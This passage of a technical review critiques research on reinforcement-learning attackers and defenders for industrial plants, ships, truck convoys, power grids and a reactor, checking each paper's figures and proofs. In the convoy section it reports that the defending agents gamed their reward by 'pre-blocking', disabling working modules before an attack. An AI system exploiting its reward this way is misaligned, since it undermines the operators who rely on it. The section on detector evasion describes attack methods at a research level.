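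Both learned teams miss about three attacks in ten. Alqithami writes that the local defenders kept detection rates above 90 percent, but precision is the only detection measure in the table that exceeds 90 percent.

HAMARL's high precision partly reflects how common attacks were in the test. The published recall, precision and accuracy are consistent only if about half the cases were attacks and HAMARL raised false alarms in about 5 percent of the others. If attacks made up 1 percent of cases, as they might in a plant that is rarely attacked, the same detector's precision would be about 12 percent, meaning that about seven in eight alarms would be false.

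These figures also suggest that training stopped well short of the best policy. With attacks in half the cases, an agent that always raised the alarm would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 per case, while a local defender with HAMARL's error rates would earn only about 0.2. The comparison assumes that the test cases resemble the training steps, but the gap is large.

Alqithami concludes that HAMARL detects attacks faster than traditional systems, yet its mean time to detection is five times that of the rule-based system. The figures may be the average time of the alarms, counted from the start of the run, rather than the delay between attack and detection. Alarms spread evenly over 1,000 steps would then average about 500, and alarms spread evenly over 200 steps would average about 100. The rule-based accuracies (47.0, 51.5 and 54.0 percent) are all multiples of 0.5 percent, which is also consistent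 with a test of 200 cases.

If the runs did differ in length like this, the learned teams' large lead in total reward would disappear too, since all three systems would earn about 1.4 per step. This is an inference from the published numbers and could be checked against the actual run lengths.

The experiments also don't show what effect adversarial training has. The results include no hierarchical team trained without a learning attacker, although Alqithami claims an improvement over such teams. They also lack separate scores for unfamiliar attacks and for an attacker retrained against frozen defenders, so the defenders have faced only the attackers that trained with them. Training a new attacker for another 1,000 episodes would probably take less than ten minutes at the reported speeds.

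### HAMARL's definition of resilience

Alqithami's definition of resilience is more demanding than the experiments. Let fᵢ be the share of time steps in which the attacker controls cell i. The compromise ratio ϱ is the average of fᵢ over all cells. A team is (ε, δ)-resilient if

Pr[ϱ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for any attacker policy the game allows. For example, with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the attacker must hold no more than 15 percent of the factory, averaged over cells and time, in at least 95 percent of runs. The requirement applies to an attacker who knows the defence as much as to a script. Unlike exploitability, it also limits how often bad runs occur.

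A weakness of ϱ is that it weights all cells and all moments equally. An attacker who holds one of the eight cells from start to finish produces a ratio of 0.125, which the example above permits in every run. If that cell controls a furnace, a plant operator would want a separate limit for it.

One attacker that exceeds the limit too often refutes a claim of resilience, but supporting the claim takes much more work. With δ = 0.05, a tester needs at least 59 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a particular attacker exceeds the limit no more than 5 percent of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Those runs don't guarantee resilience against other attackers. Alqithami's results table contains no values of ϱ, so it doesn't show whether HAMARL meets the definition for any ε and δ.

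### Two theorems that do not hold

Alqithami also offers two theorems in support of HAMARL. The first states that joint training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own policy. In the proof, Alqithami argues that training ends at a stationary point, where every agent's gradient is zero, and treats this as an equilibrium.

Both players can have zero gradients without either playing even a locally best response. Suppose the defender chooses a number x and receives x² − y², while the attacker chooses y and receives y² − x². At x = y = 0 both gradients are zero, but each player gains by moving their own number in either direction.

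The proof also doesn't show that training reaches a stationary point. It assumes the other agents stay fixed during each update, but in joint training they change too, and gradient play can then cycle forever, as it does in matching pennies. Even a true local equilibrium would give limited protection, because the attacker couldn't gain from small changes to its policy but might still gain from a completely different plan.

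The second theorem claims that the attacker can't hold the whole factory in the long run if the defenders' penalty for a compromised cell, c, is large enough compared with the attacker's reward for it, rₐ. The main step in the proof is the inequality

rₐϱN − cϱN ≤ 0,

where N is the number of cells. Alqithami concludes from this that ϱ ≤ rₐ/c, which is below 1 if c exceeds rₐ. But ϱN appears in both terms, so it cancels and leaves rₐ ≤ c. No bound on ϱ follows. With rₐ = 1, c = 2 and all eight cells permanently compromised, the left side is 8 − 16 = −8, and the inequality holds even though the attacker controls everything.

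Raising the penalty c would not fix the argument. In the proof, the defenders minimize c times the expected number of compromised cells, and the same policy does this for every positive c. If the defenders have no action that removes the intruder, the attacker keeps every cell however large the penalty. The claimed result would also be weak if true, because ϱ stays below 1 even when an attacker permanently holds seven of eight cells.

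### Machinery controls on a ship

Wilson and colleagues built IPMSRL, a simulator of the system that lets a crew monitor and control a ship's machinery. Its critical components are the propulsion system and the chilled-water plants. The attacker begins on a less critical component, such as an operator screen or a network switch, and spreads from there. Each infected component can spread the infection independently, so the defenders' job quickly gets harder if they delay.

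Two defenders take turns, and on each turn a defender can contain a component, clean it, return it to service or wait. Containment stops the infection from spreading but takes the component out of operation. More serious infections take longer to treat. The defenders win if they remove every infection and return every contained component to service within 50 steps. They lose if the attacker infects a critical component, and any other result is a draw. IPMSRL doesn't model the engines or the cooling water, so the results don't show how long the ship could safely run with its controls impaired.

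The attacker is a script. One setting determines how often it heads directly for critical components rather than moving at random. Others determine how fast an infection develops and how likely it is to spread. Varying these settings would produce a mixture of scripts, but the attacker never learns from the defenders' behaviour.

The main experiment varied the probability that an infection triggers an alert. Wilson and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

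| Probability of an alert | Average outcome | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.496 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.546 | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 23.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.977 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.3 |

Wilson and colleagues report that the defenders won more than 97.5 percent of episodes at an alert probability of 0.75. The defenders' average score of 0.977 supports this only if they almost never drew. If every episode they did not win was a draw, they won about 95 percent. The average score at an alert probability of 0.5 is consistent with winning anywhere from 58 to 79 percent of episodes. On a ship, a loss means that the attacker has reached the propulsion or cooling system, so the difference between a draw and a loss matters more than this score suggests.

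When no alerts arrived, almost every episode ended in a draw. The defenders may have prevented losses by keeping components contained, which would also leave parts of the control system out of service. The average reward was −4.9, compared with 0.98 when every alert arrived, which is consistent with heavy disruption.

When alerts were reliable, the defenders usually won within four steps, so they mostly dealt with infections that had barely spread. Their high win rates are little evidence of how they would handle an intruder who had already taken over several components undetected. The missing alerts were also random, whereas an attacker who can choose which alerts to suppress would hide the ones that matter most. Han and colleagues found that deliberately chosen errors introduced during a defender's training did far more harm than random ones.

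Training methods also affected how quickly the defenders learned and how quickly they won. Defenders that shared a critic during training reached a perfect average outcome after 800,000 steps, while those with separate critics averaged 0.966 after a million. In another comparison, defenders rewarded only for the condition of the network won almost every episode but took about ten steps to do so. Defenders also rewarded for their individual actions and for the final outcome took 3.2 steps. The slower defenders gave an intruder about three times as long to cause damage, which win rates alone would not show.

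Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that agents would need to cope with other attacks, networks and priorities before operators could trust them on real control systems, but they did not test whether the agents could.

In the third CAGE Challenge, a team protects a drone swarm. The attacker is also a script, and the contest is over the drones' communications network rather than their flight control, so the challenge belongs on the same low rung of the ladder as IPMSRL.

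### A convoy with false positions

Cheah and colleagues simulate a convoy in which an automated truck follows one with a driver. The attacker takes over a module on the lead truck's internal network and broadcasts false positions, which draw both trucks off their route. The trucks stray further the longer the attack continues.

Blocking the false positions is not enough, because the navigation module rejects any reading too far from its current estimate, a normal precaution against noise. Once the attacker has corrupted the estimate, the module rejects the true position as well. The defence, Co-Decyber, therefore needs one agent to isolate the source of the false data and another to reset the navigation module. If the reset comes first, the false data can corrupt the estimate again. In this simple example, physical and digital recovery depend on each other, which the ship simulator can't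 represent.

Co-Decyber faces an attacker program that follows fixed rules with some random variation. The designers vary where in the truck the attack begins, when it starts, how much noise there is and how soon the detection system, which is also scripted, reports it. Co-Decyber has therefore not faced an attacker that adapts to it.

Cheah and colleagues say they avoided a learning attacker because it would have complicated training, and because the two sides might have specialized in beating each other or exploited quirks of the simulator. These are reasonable objections to joint training, but they don't rule out training an attacker after the defence is frozen, when it can no longer specialize.

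The agents earn reward for the result of the mission:

| Result for each truck | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arrives on time with its cargo | 5 |
| Arrives late with its cargo | 4 |
| Arrives without its cargo | 2 |
| Does not arrive | 0 |

This reward does not directly depend on keeping the truck's systems available, and the agents all learned early on to exploit that by disabling or blocking the relevant module before the attack could begin. Cheah and colleagues call this "pre-blocking". It is effective against a known attack, but on a real truck it would mean permanently losing a working module. In response, the researchers improved the training data and gave the agents more information, and they plan to add a reward for keeping systems available.

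In the hardest test, the attack could start from the media module or either of two GPS modules. The trained pair earned the full 5 points against attacks from the media module and one of the GPS modules. When the attack came from the other GPS module, the isolating agent disconnected a distance sensor instead, and the pair scored 0. The average score would be 3.3 if the three sources were equally likely, but an attacker who had studied the defence would always choose the unprotected source, and the score would be 0.

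The final policy also still does some pre-blocking. One agent isolates the media module without any alarm, and the other resets the navigation module regardless of what it observes. These actions work in the test, where an attack always comes, but could disrupt a truck operating normally.

A single successful policy is also limited evidence about the training method. Cheah and colleagues note that often only one of the 50 combinations of training settings they sampled gave good results. Co-Decyber has the advantage of speed, making ten decisions per second, while the defender in Le and Stadler's two-tank plant acts every 30 seconds.

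### Slow wear in a mixing plant

Pasikhani and colleagues studied the attacker's side, with water treatment as the motivating example. In their rig, two storage tanks feed a mixing tank through a pump and valves, which an industrial controller operates according to a recipe. The attack delays messages between the controller and the equipment without changing their contents. The pump and valves then operate at slightly the wrong times, which can spoil the mixture and wear out the equipment.

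Two learning agents carry out the attack. A scheduler decides when to interfere and for how long, and a disturber decides which messages to delay. Their shared reward increases with disruption and falls as the attack becomes easier to detect. They were trained in simulation, then tested against new detectors on the physical rig. This suggests that an attacker may not need to practise on the real plant, where failed attempts could reveal the attack.

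The five detectors are neural networks of different designs. The table gives the median recall across the five for a slow attack meant to stay hidden and an aggressive one meant to cause damage quickly. An attacker with partial knowledge knows what types of detector the plant uses and how such detectors typically prepare their data. An attacker with full knowledge has the detectors' internal settings.

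| Attack | Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Recall | Recall after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delays | None | 0.956 | Not reported |
| Slow | None | 0.696 | 0.69 |
| Slow | Partial | 0.314 | 0.45 |
| Slow | Full | 0.0009 | 0.06 |
| Aggressive | None | 0.700 | 0.71 |
| Aggressive | Partial | 0.600 | 0.68 |
| Aggressive | Full | 0.002 | 0.07 |

These detectors missed about 30 percent of the learned slow attack's malicious activity when the attacker knew nothing about them, and practically all of it when the attacker knew everything. Keeping their settings secret therefore helps, but an attacker with only partial knowledge still evaded detection more than two-thirds of the time. A test with random delays would have made the detectors look excellent.

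Even the recall of 0.70 overstates how well the detectors performed. When the attacker had no knowledge, their median precision against the slow attack was 0.51, so about half their alarms were false. If half the test data came from attacks, a detector that flagged 70 percent of it at random would have had about the same recall and a precision of about 0.50.

Adversarial training helped most against attackers with partial knowledge. Against attackers with no knowledge, it raised the detectors' precision from about 0.51 to 0.60 but hardly changed recall. The adversarially trained detectors still missed more than 90% of attacks when attackers had full knowledge.

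A combination of three detectors had an average recall of 0.33 across the attacks. Adding adjustable alarm thresholds, data cleaning and adversarial training against a fixed attacker raised this to 0.49. When the training attacker adapted instead, recall was slightly lower, at 0.45, so training against a learning attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a better detector. The best combination, which included a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 0.52 and so missed almost half the malicious activity.

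The attacks had modest physical effects. Across 100 runs, the slow attack caused an average error of 3 percent relative to the control system's targets, and the aggressive attack caused 9 percent. In separate runs used to tune the slow attack, the chosen version increased the number of equipment cycles by 7.9 percent and reduced throughput by 4.1 percent. Extra cycles measure wear only indirectly, so these figures don't show how much sooner a valve would fail.

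More damage did not make the attack much easier to detect. When Pasikhani and colleagues gave disruption the most weight in the tuning runs, cycles rose by 10.8 percent, while average recall rose only from 0.12 to 0.16. Both recall figures are far below the 0.70 measured in the main test for an attacker with no knowledge, so the conditions must have differed. Average recall was also below 0.70 in a comparison of attack designs, at 0.063 for the pair of agents and 0.417 for a single agent that made both decisions.

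This is the only one of the five studies that trained attackers against an existing defence and then tested them on physical equipment. However, the detectors did not respond by isolating equipment or changing how the plant ran, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a defending team could limit the damage. Pasikhani and colleagues also excluded defences that check whether readings obey known physical relationships. Such a check might help if it tested the right relationship. BALLAST's comparison of a tank's volume with the flow in and out could miss a late valve command, because the volume would still match the flow. A check on how quickly a valve responds would be more relevant.

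### An arms race in a digital twin

Malikussaid and Sutiyo propose ARC, a method for finding such attacks before an intruder does. It uses a digital twin, a detailed simulation that engineers keep synchronized with a real plant. An attacker and a detector take turns learning inside the twin, so failed attacks damage nothing. They test ARC on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. ARC's twin combines equations for the reactor's materials and heat with a neural network that corrects the equations' errors.

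Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker changes settings such as valve positions and pump speeds, within realistic limits. It earns reward for pushing the process away from its targets and loses reward as the detector's suspicion rises.
2. The trained attacker generates a new set of attacks. The software adds variants that alter only a few readings, because a real intruder is unlikely to control every sensor.
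3. The detector trains on data that is half normal operation, 20 percent new attacks, 10 percent variants and 20 percent attacks from earlier rounds. The older attacks are there to reduce forgetting.

The detector combines three models that each detect a different kind of unusual behaviour. Malikussaid and Sutiyo measure it by F1, which combines precision and recall in one score between 0 and 1. Against an attack that the learning attacker discovered, F1 rose from 0.65 before this training to 0.89 after it. The detection delay fell from more than 20 minutes to three and a half minutes, and before the training the detector had also missed many attacks.

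The discovered attack shows why the simulation should include the physical process. The attacker changed the reactor's cooling slowly over 90 minutes, which looked like ordinary drift. It then changed two other settings together, and the weakened process went into a cascading failure. The original detector evaluated the second stage on its own and missed its significance. A simulator that records only which machines an intruder controls could not have revealed this two-stage attack.

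The improvement in detection is less informative, because the detector had trained on the attacks used to test it. Malikussaid and Sutiyo acknowledge this, but argue that ARC's value lies in continually finding and correcting weaknesses. The discovered attack supports the claim about finding weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't show whether the corrections protect against an attacker from outside the training process.

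There is a little evidence that the detector also improved against attacks it had not specifically trained on. Against an attack that replays old data, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.93 and the detection delay fell from 450 seconds to 65. Malikussaid and Sutiyo do not list this attack among the learning attacker's discoveries, so the detector may not have trained on it specifically.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo also credit the arms race with the improvement, because F1 falls back to 0.65 without it. But that comparison removes all training on learned attacks, so it doesn't separate the benefit of repeated rounds from the benefit of training once on a fixed collection of attacks. On the mixing rig, training once on a fixed collection did slightly better than adaptive training. Malikussaid and Sutiyo also claim to have validated ARC on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research,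 but all the detection scores they report are for the chemical process.

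## Power grids and process control under worst-case attack

Power engineers have long designed grids to survive the loss of equipment, whatever the cause. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must keep running within its limits after losing any one of them, and the N-K rule extends this to K losses at once. Researchers who start from this rule treat the defender as a controller that keeps the electricity or the process running, and the attacker as an optimiser that looks for the most damaging change that physics and a fixed budget allow. Their simulations include physical effects that the office-network simulations leave out. But the defender is usually one central controller, and it usually deals with the effects of an intrusion without trying to evict the intruder.

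### Preparing for a lost line

Checking N-1 is manageable on a small grid, since 59 power lines take 59 simulations at each moment. But there are 455,126 ways to lose four of the 59 at once, so an operator who wants protection against four losses has to search for the worst combinations instead of checking them all every few minutes.

In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) extended the N-1 criterion over time, so that a grid must be ready to lose a line at every moment of a week. To score a controller, they simulate the loss of each of ten lines and check whether any other line would overload. The score puts 95 percent of its weight on the worst fifth of the ten lines, so eight safe lines can't make up for two dangerous ones.

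Omnes and colleagues wrote a scripted opponent for a 2020 contest in the series Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software controllers run a simulated grid by switching connections and adjusting generators. The opponent cuts one line a day for four hours, at a random time, and is more likely to cut heavily loaded lines. A leading controller from a contest without an opponent scored 58.2 when there were no attacks and 19.1 against this opponent. The best controller prepared for attacks scored 71.2 without them and 61.1 with them. Omnes and colleagues had only one strong controller from the contest without attacks, so they could not be sure that training for attacks explained the difference. They did not test the controllers against a trained opponent.

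### An attacker that learns which line to cut

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained attackers against winning agents from these contests, which were kept fixed. The attacker could cut one line about every four hours and could choose from roughly a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss would immediately black out the grid, although a real attacker would pick those first.

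They then retrained one winning controller against different opponents. The table gives its scores on a grid with 59 lines. A score of 100 is the best possible, and 0 is the score for doing nothing on a grid that nobody attacks.

| Opponent in training | No attack | Random line | Random, favoring loaded lines | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random line | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
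| Random, favoring loaded lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Trained attacker | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against random cuts helped the controller withstand random cuts but made it slightly worse against the trained attacker. It improved in every condition, including no attack, when it trained against that attacker instead. The grid then stayed up for nearly 28 hours on average under the trained attacker, up from less than four. However, the attacker stayed fixed while the controller adapted to it. Pan and colleagues left repeated rounds to future work and report no new attacker trained against the improved controller, so the controller's worst case could be well below −39.0.

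The attackers also worked against controllers they had not practised on. An attacker that had practised on the third-placed controller from one contest reduced that controller's score to −50.6, while one that had practised on the winner reduced the third-placed controller's score to −64.9. Practising on the actual target produced the weaker attack, which is evidence that the training had not found a best response. The result also suggests that secrecy protects a grid controller less than it protects a network defender, because the grid determines which lines are critical, and an attacker can find them by practising on any competent controller.

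A later study, *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), found that training with an opponent lowered rewards and reduced the variation between training runs. It interprets the smaller variation as a sign of robustness, but similar training curves don't show how well the controllers would perform against a new attacker.

### Training on the worst attack that a solver can find

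Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, use an optimisation program as the attacker. Their defender controls large batteries, and the attacker reduces the output of power stations. The method has three levels:

1. Generate grid states. For a given demand, a solver finds the cheapest generator outputs that obey the power-flow equations and keep every voltage, line and generator within its limits.
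2. Find the worst attack on each state. The attacker picks a number yᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vulnerable generator i, which cuts its output from pᵢ to (1 − yᵢ)pᵢ. The yᵢ may add up to at most K. A solver looks for the choice that most increases operating costs and violations of the voltage and line limits.
3. Train the response. A reinforcement-learning controller sees the voltages, power flows into the grid and battery charge levels after the attack. It sets how much each battery charges or discharges and how much it supports the local voltage.

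During training, the controller tries out actions that could break a limit. The method therefore finds P(a), the allowed action closest to the proposed action a, and carries out a blend of the two:

a′ = βa + (1 − β)P(a)

The weight β starts at 0 and reaches 1 halfway through training. Suppose a line limit allows a battery to discharge at no more than 50 MW, and the controller proposes 80. The battery discharges at 50 MW when β = 0, at 65 when β = 0.5 and at 80 when β = 1. Meanwhile, penalties for violations are meant to teach the controller to propose allowed actions by itself.

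This does not ensure safety throughout training, although Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues write that it does. P(a) is by definition the allowed action closest to a, so any action closer to a is forbidden. Blending moves the action from P(a) towards a, so a forbidden proposal stays forbidden for any β above 0, although the violation is small at first. This does no harm in a simulator, but it rules out training on a real grid. The finished controller has no correction step, so only what it learned in training keeps it within the limits. BALLAST, the water-treatment defence described earlier, instead checks each action before carrying it out.

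The controller was tested on two standard grid models, one with 30 buses (the connection points of a grid) and one with 57, with K set to 4 in both. It kept within every limit in all 500 test scenarios, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 5,000. If the number was 500, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. The controller's costs differed from the solver's by an average of 5.2 percent on the smaller grid and 2.0 percent on the larger.

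The learned controller takes 0.21 milliseconds per decision, and the paper reports that the solver's computational burden is 817 times the controller's. If this ratio refers to running time, the solver takes about 0.17 seconds, which meets the paper's requirement of a response within one second. The learned controller's speed would then matter mainly on larger grids.

The attack set is also smaller than "N-K" suggests. The attacker can only reach generators that have a battery beside them, and cannot attack the batteries. The 30-bus grid has five such sites. Assuming one generator at each, there are only five ways to shut down four completely. The 57-bus grid has four sites, so a limit of four doesn't restrict the attacker. In the published example, the worst-affected voltage fell to 0.97 of its nominal value, still inside the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. The lines were a harder test,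 since the flow on one rose from a normal level of at most 35 MW to about 252 MW.

A more serious problem is that level 2 looks for the attack that does the most damage before the batteries respond. Suppose attack X would do 100 units of damage, of which the batteries can prevent 95, while attack Y would do 60, of which they can prevent 10. The solver picks X, so the controller trains on an attack that does 5 units of damage once the batteries respond. An attacker who has studied the controller picks Y and does 50. The solver also searches locally, so it can miss the attack that does the most damage even before the batteries respond. The paper reports no test with an attacker who optimises against the finished controller.

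### Defending many small energy sources

Solar panels, batteries and other small sources spread control over many owners, which makes a team of defenders more natural. Chung and Zhang, whose adversarial training is described above, used one agent for a 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) instead gives each of several linked local grids its own agent. Each agent observes only its own grid's condition and controls only that grid's equipment. Its reward includes penalties for cutting off customers, disconnecting from neighbouring grids and raising false alarms. These penalties reflect problems an operator would recognise, unlike a fixed penalty for each compromised machine.

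A company that manages small sources for their owners often has no model of the local network. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, use the physics of the network to detect attacks anyway. The defender makes small, secret changes to the power output of some sources and watches the voltage at others. If active power changes by ΔP and reactive power by ΔQ, the voltage should change by about

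ΔV ≈ x_p ΔP + x_q ΔQ

The defender estimates the coefficients x_p and x_q from earlier responses. If the expected response is missing, someone may have altered the readings or the commands. A learned policy, guided by a Stackelberg model of several types of attacker, picks the size and timing of the secret changes. The method reportedly worked on networks with 13 and 123 buses. But its formula holds only near the current operating point, and an attacker who learned the secret signal could forge the expected response.

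In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) compare known attacks with a learning attacker on the same grids. Their defender keeps reassigning the labels on the grid's sensors, so forged readings land on the wrong sensors and set off alarms. They first tested it on new examples of the attacks it had trained on. Then they trained an attacker, adapted the defender to it, froze the defender, and trained the attacker again against it. In the table, "undetected" is the share of forged readings that reach the intended sensor without an alarm. "Error" is how far the reconstructed measurements are from the true ones at the points under attack.

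| Grid | Undetected, known attacks | Undetected, trained attacker | Error, known attacks | Error, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.2% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
| 57 buses | 2.9% | 1.8% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118 buses | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The defender misses about as many attacks from the trained attacker as from the known ones, but the error is much larger on every grid. Haider and colleagues report an increase of up to 2.6 times, but their own figures for the 118-bus grid show a fourfold rise. The error matters more to a grid operator than the number of missed attacks, because controllers act on the measurements whether or not an alarm has sounded.

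A second defender, trained by a different method, had a smaller error on the 57-bus grid (38.5 percent). This is weak evidence that the second defender is more robust, because the attacker had trained only against the first.

### A reactor's feedwater and a chemical plant

Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants*, model the computers that control the water supply to a reactor's steam generators. The attacker can compromise the sensors, the main computer or its backup. The defender can switch from the main computer to the backup, from the backup to manual control, and from the sensors to an approximate model that predicts their readings. No switch is reversible during an attack. These choices produce 16 possible states, each with an assumed probability of core damage per step:

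| State of the system | Probability of core damage per step |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.00001 |
| Manual control with the approximate model | 0.0001 |
| Any compromised component in use | 0.001 |

The attacker and defender learn at the same time by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each pair of moves in each state. They choose moves using a Stackelberg model, in which either side can be the one that commits first. When the defender leads, it first replaces the sensors with the approximate model. The attacker compromises the main computer, and the defender switches to the backup and then to manual control. When the attacker leads, the published strategies follow a different sequence but also end in manual control with the approximate model.

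That fallback is safe from this attacker, but it raises the risk of core damage to ten times the normal level. Ten steps in the fallback are as dangerous as one step with a compromised component. Vaddi and colleagues end each training run when the system reaches the fallback, so training would never expose the defender to the extra risk of staying there. The defender also makes its first switch at the first sign of an intruder, so a false alarm could start the move to the fallback.

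The model has only 16 states, so a tester could calculate the best response exactly. The result would cover attackers with these three options, but the model assumes that both sides see everything and that every action succeeds.

In a doctoral thesis, Smith (2025) trained attackers and defenders on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Malikussaid and Sutiyo later tested their detector. The attacker usually forced a shutdown in just under three minutes by making the reactor pressure swing back and forth, and some versions disrupted the plant in as little as 25 seconds. The attacker usually altered both the control targets and the sensor readings. The defender had learned to leave a healthy plant alone, but under attack it only occasionally kept the plant running longer.

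### What physics gives the defender

The physical laws that govern a grid or a reactor don't change when an attacker changes tactics. An operator with a good model can work out in advance what happens if a line fails, without knowing how an intruder might cut it. Physics also limits what an attacker can do at once, since a generator can't lose more than its full output. Haider and colleagues also assume that forged frequency readings must change gradually to look plausible, which gives the defence time to react.

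Many processes also have a safe state to return to. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one successful contest controller that restores the grid's standard layout whenever conditions are safe, so that the grid is in a familiar state when the next disturbance comes. A chemical plant can shut down, though it loses production, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout the attacker wants.

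These advantages depend on an accurate model. The feedwater defender uses an approximate model of the plant, and the researchers simply assume that its errors raise the risk of core damage by a certain amount. If they raise it by more, the retreat could be more dangerous than the attack. The attacker can also exploit the physics, as with the pressure swings that shut down the chemical plant.

Grid controllers are also vulnerable to well-timed attacks. Omnes and colleagues found that grids became less able to survive a lost line when demand was high, and no controller stayed robust through the hardest weeks. Their opponent attacks at a random hour, but a real attacker with access to a line's controls can wait for a cold evening, when demand peaks, or for a windless day when other generation is scarce. An average over all hours hides this vulnerability, so a test should also report performance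 in the worst hour.

### When a worst case covers an attacker who learns

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, but a worst-case calculation can give an upper bound. If L(π, β) ≤ c for every strategy β in a set B, no attacker who stays within B can do more than c of damage, however long it trains. For this bound to hold, B must contain whole sequences of moves, and the calculation must include the finished defender's responses and produce either the true maximum or a figure that is certainly no smaller.

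N-1 can meet these conditions. Simulating the loss of each line in turn finds the true worst case for an attacker who can cut only one line, provided the model is right. The same argument covers a long campaign if the controller always returns the grid to a state that survives any single loss before the attacker can strike again. The controllers that Pan and colleagues tested often failed at the first attack, since a single well-chosen cut usually caused a blackout.

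The three-level method does not yet provide an upper bound, because its solver ignores the batteries' response. A tester could easily fix part of this problem on the 30-bus grid. With one generator at each of the five sites, there are only 30 ways to shut down between one and four of them, so the tester could try them all against the finished controller in each grid state. Partial shutdowns and attacks that change from hour to hour would still need a search, and a learning attacker is a reasonable tool for that.

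Calculations of this kind cover only attacks in the set. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested a grid controller with falsified inputs. The controller kept more than 90 percent of its reward when an attacker shifted readings by at most 10 percent, but less than 30 percent against a learning attacker that could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. Because the second attacker both learned and had more actions available, the test doesn't show how much each difference contributed, but a guarantee for 10 percent shifts would not have covered that attacker.

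Attacks in several stages can also fall outside the set, even if every stage is in it. In the battery study, each training run covers one day and begins with the batteries 90 percent full. A battery discharging at 80 MW, the highest power rating in the study, would be empty in about 11 hours. An attacker could spend the first day forcing the batteries to discharge and strike again on the second, when they hold little charge. Both attacks could stay within the limit of four generators, but the controller never started a day with empty batteries in training. A campaign that lasts weeks offers many more such opportunities, including the slow wear on valves that Pasikhani and colleagues caused in their mixing plant, which a one-day simulation would barely show.

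## Testbeds, field experience and present-day attackers

A defender trained in a simulator can fail on a real network even if the attacker does nothing new, because alerts arrive late, commands fail and ordinary users do things that look suspicious. Hicks and colleagues distinguish two gaps between simulator and reality. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from turning a network's continuous activity into the separate time steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. An exact copy of the network would close the virtualisation gap but not the modelling gap.

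### From a simulator to 37 machines

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, encountered both gaps. They trained defenders in the MAL Simulator and tested them on a cyber range (a network of virtual machines for security exercises) maintained by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The range's 37 machines handle maintenance records, spare parts and salaries, and it includes no physical process. Every 30 seconds, a single defending agent could shut down a machine, cut its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait.

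The attacker was Lore, a tool that picks and carries out attacks automatically. Each run lasted two hours. In its narrow setting, Lore followed the fastest route to a payroll server. In its broad setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available. The table gives average losses with simulated staff at work on the network. The figures in brackets are the part of each loss caused by the defender's own actions.

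| Defender | Narrow attacker | Broad attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 (0) | 10,875 (0) |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 (8,046) | 12,157 (10,107) |
| Learned, with perfect alerts in training | 13,205 (11,770) | 14,270 (12,456) |
| Learned, with 1% alert errors in training | 5,812 (4,157) | 8,597 (5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (815) | 2,875 (1,069) |

Against both attackers, the defender trained with perfect alerts did worse than no defence. The one trained with some alert errors lost less, but against the narrow attacker it still lost twice as much as no defence. Against the broad attacker it beat no defence by about 2,300 points, but its scores varied so much (a standard deviation of 4,745) that, with seven or eight runs in each condition, the gap could be chance.

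The people did best overall, though there were only five of them. Against the narrow attacker, even they did no better than having no defence. That attacker compromises few valuable machines, and the scenario penalizes lost availability heavily. The published averages imply that compromised machines would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the better learned defender to beat having no defence against it.

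False alarms explain much of the learned defenders' loss. With staff at work and no attacker present, each check had a 3.3 percent chance of raising a false alert for each attack step that the defender monitors. At one check every 30 seconds, that is about 95 false alerts a day for each step. The better defender had trained with a false-alert rate of 1 percent, and the simulated staff raised its loss against the narrow attacker by about 80 percent.

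Nyberg and colleagues also describe practical problems that a simulator would have hidden:

- Shutdown and blocking commands sometimes failed because the monitoring system's queues were full, while the defender assumed that they had worked.
- The first version of the blocking command also cut off the alerts from the blocked machine, so the defender could no longer see what happened there.
- The simulated staff could at first switch machines on, and they undid the defender's shutdowns.
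- A fault left Lore almost inactive for several rounds. The researchers credited the defenders until they compared them with no defence.

They conclude that the approach is still far from practical for a real organisation. The experiment also tests transfer more than robustness, because nobody trained Lore against the finished defenders.

### Other transfers

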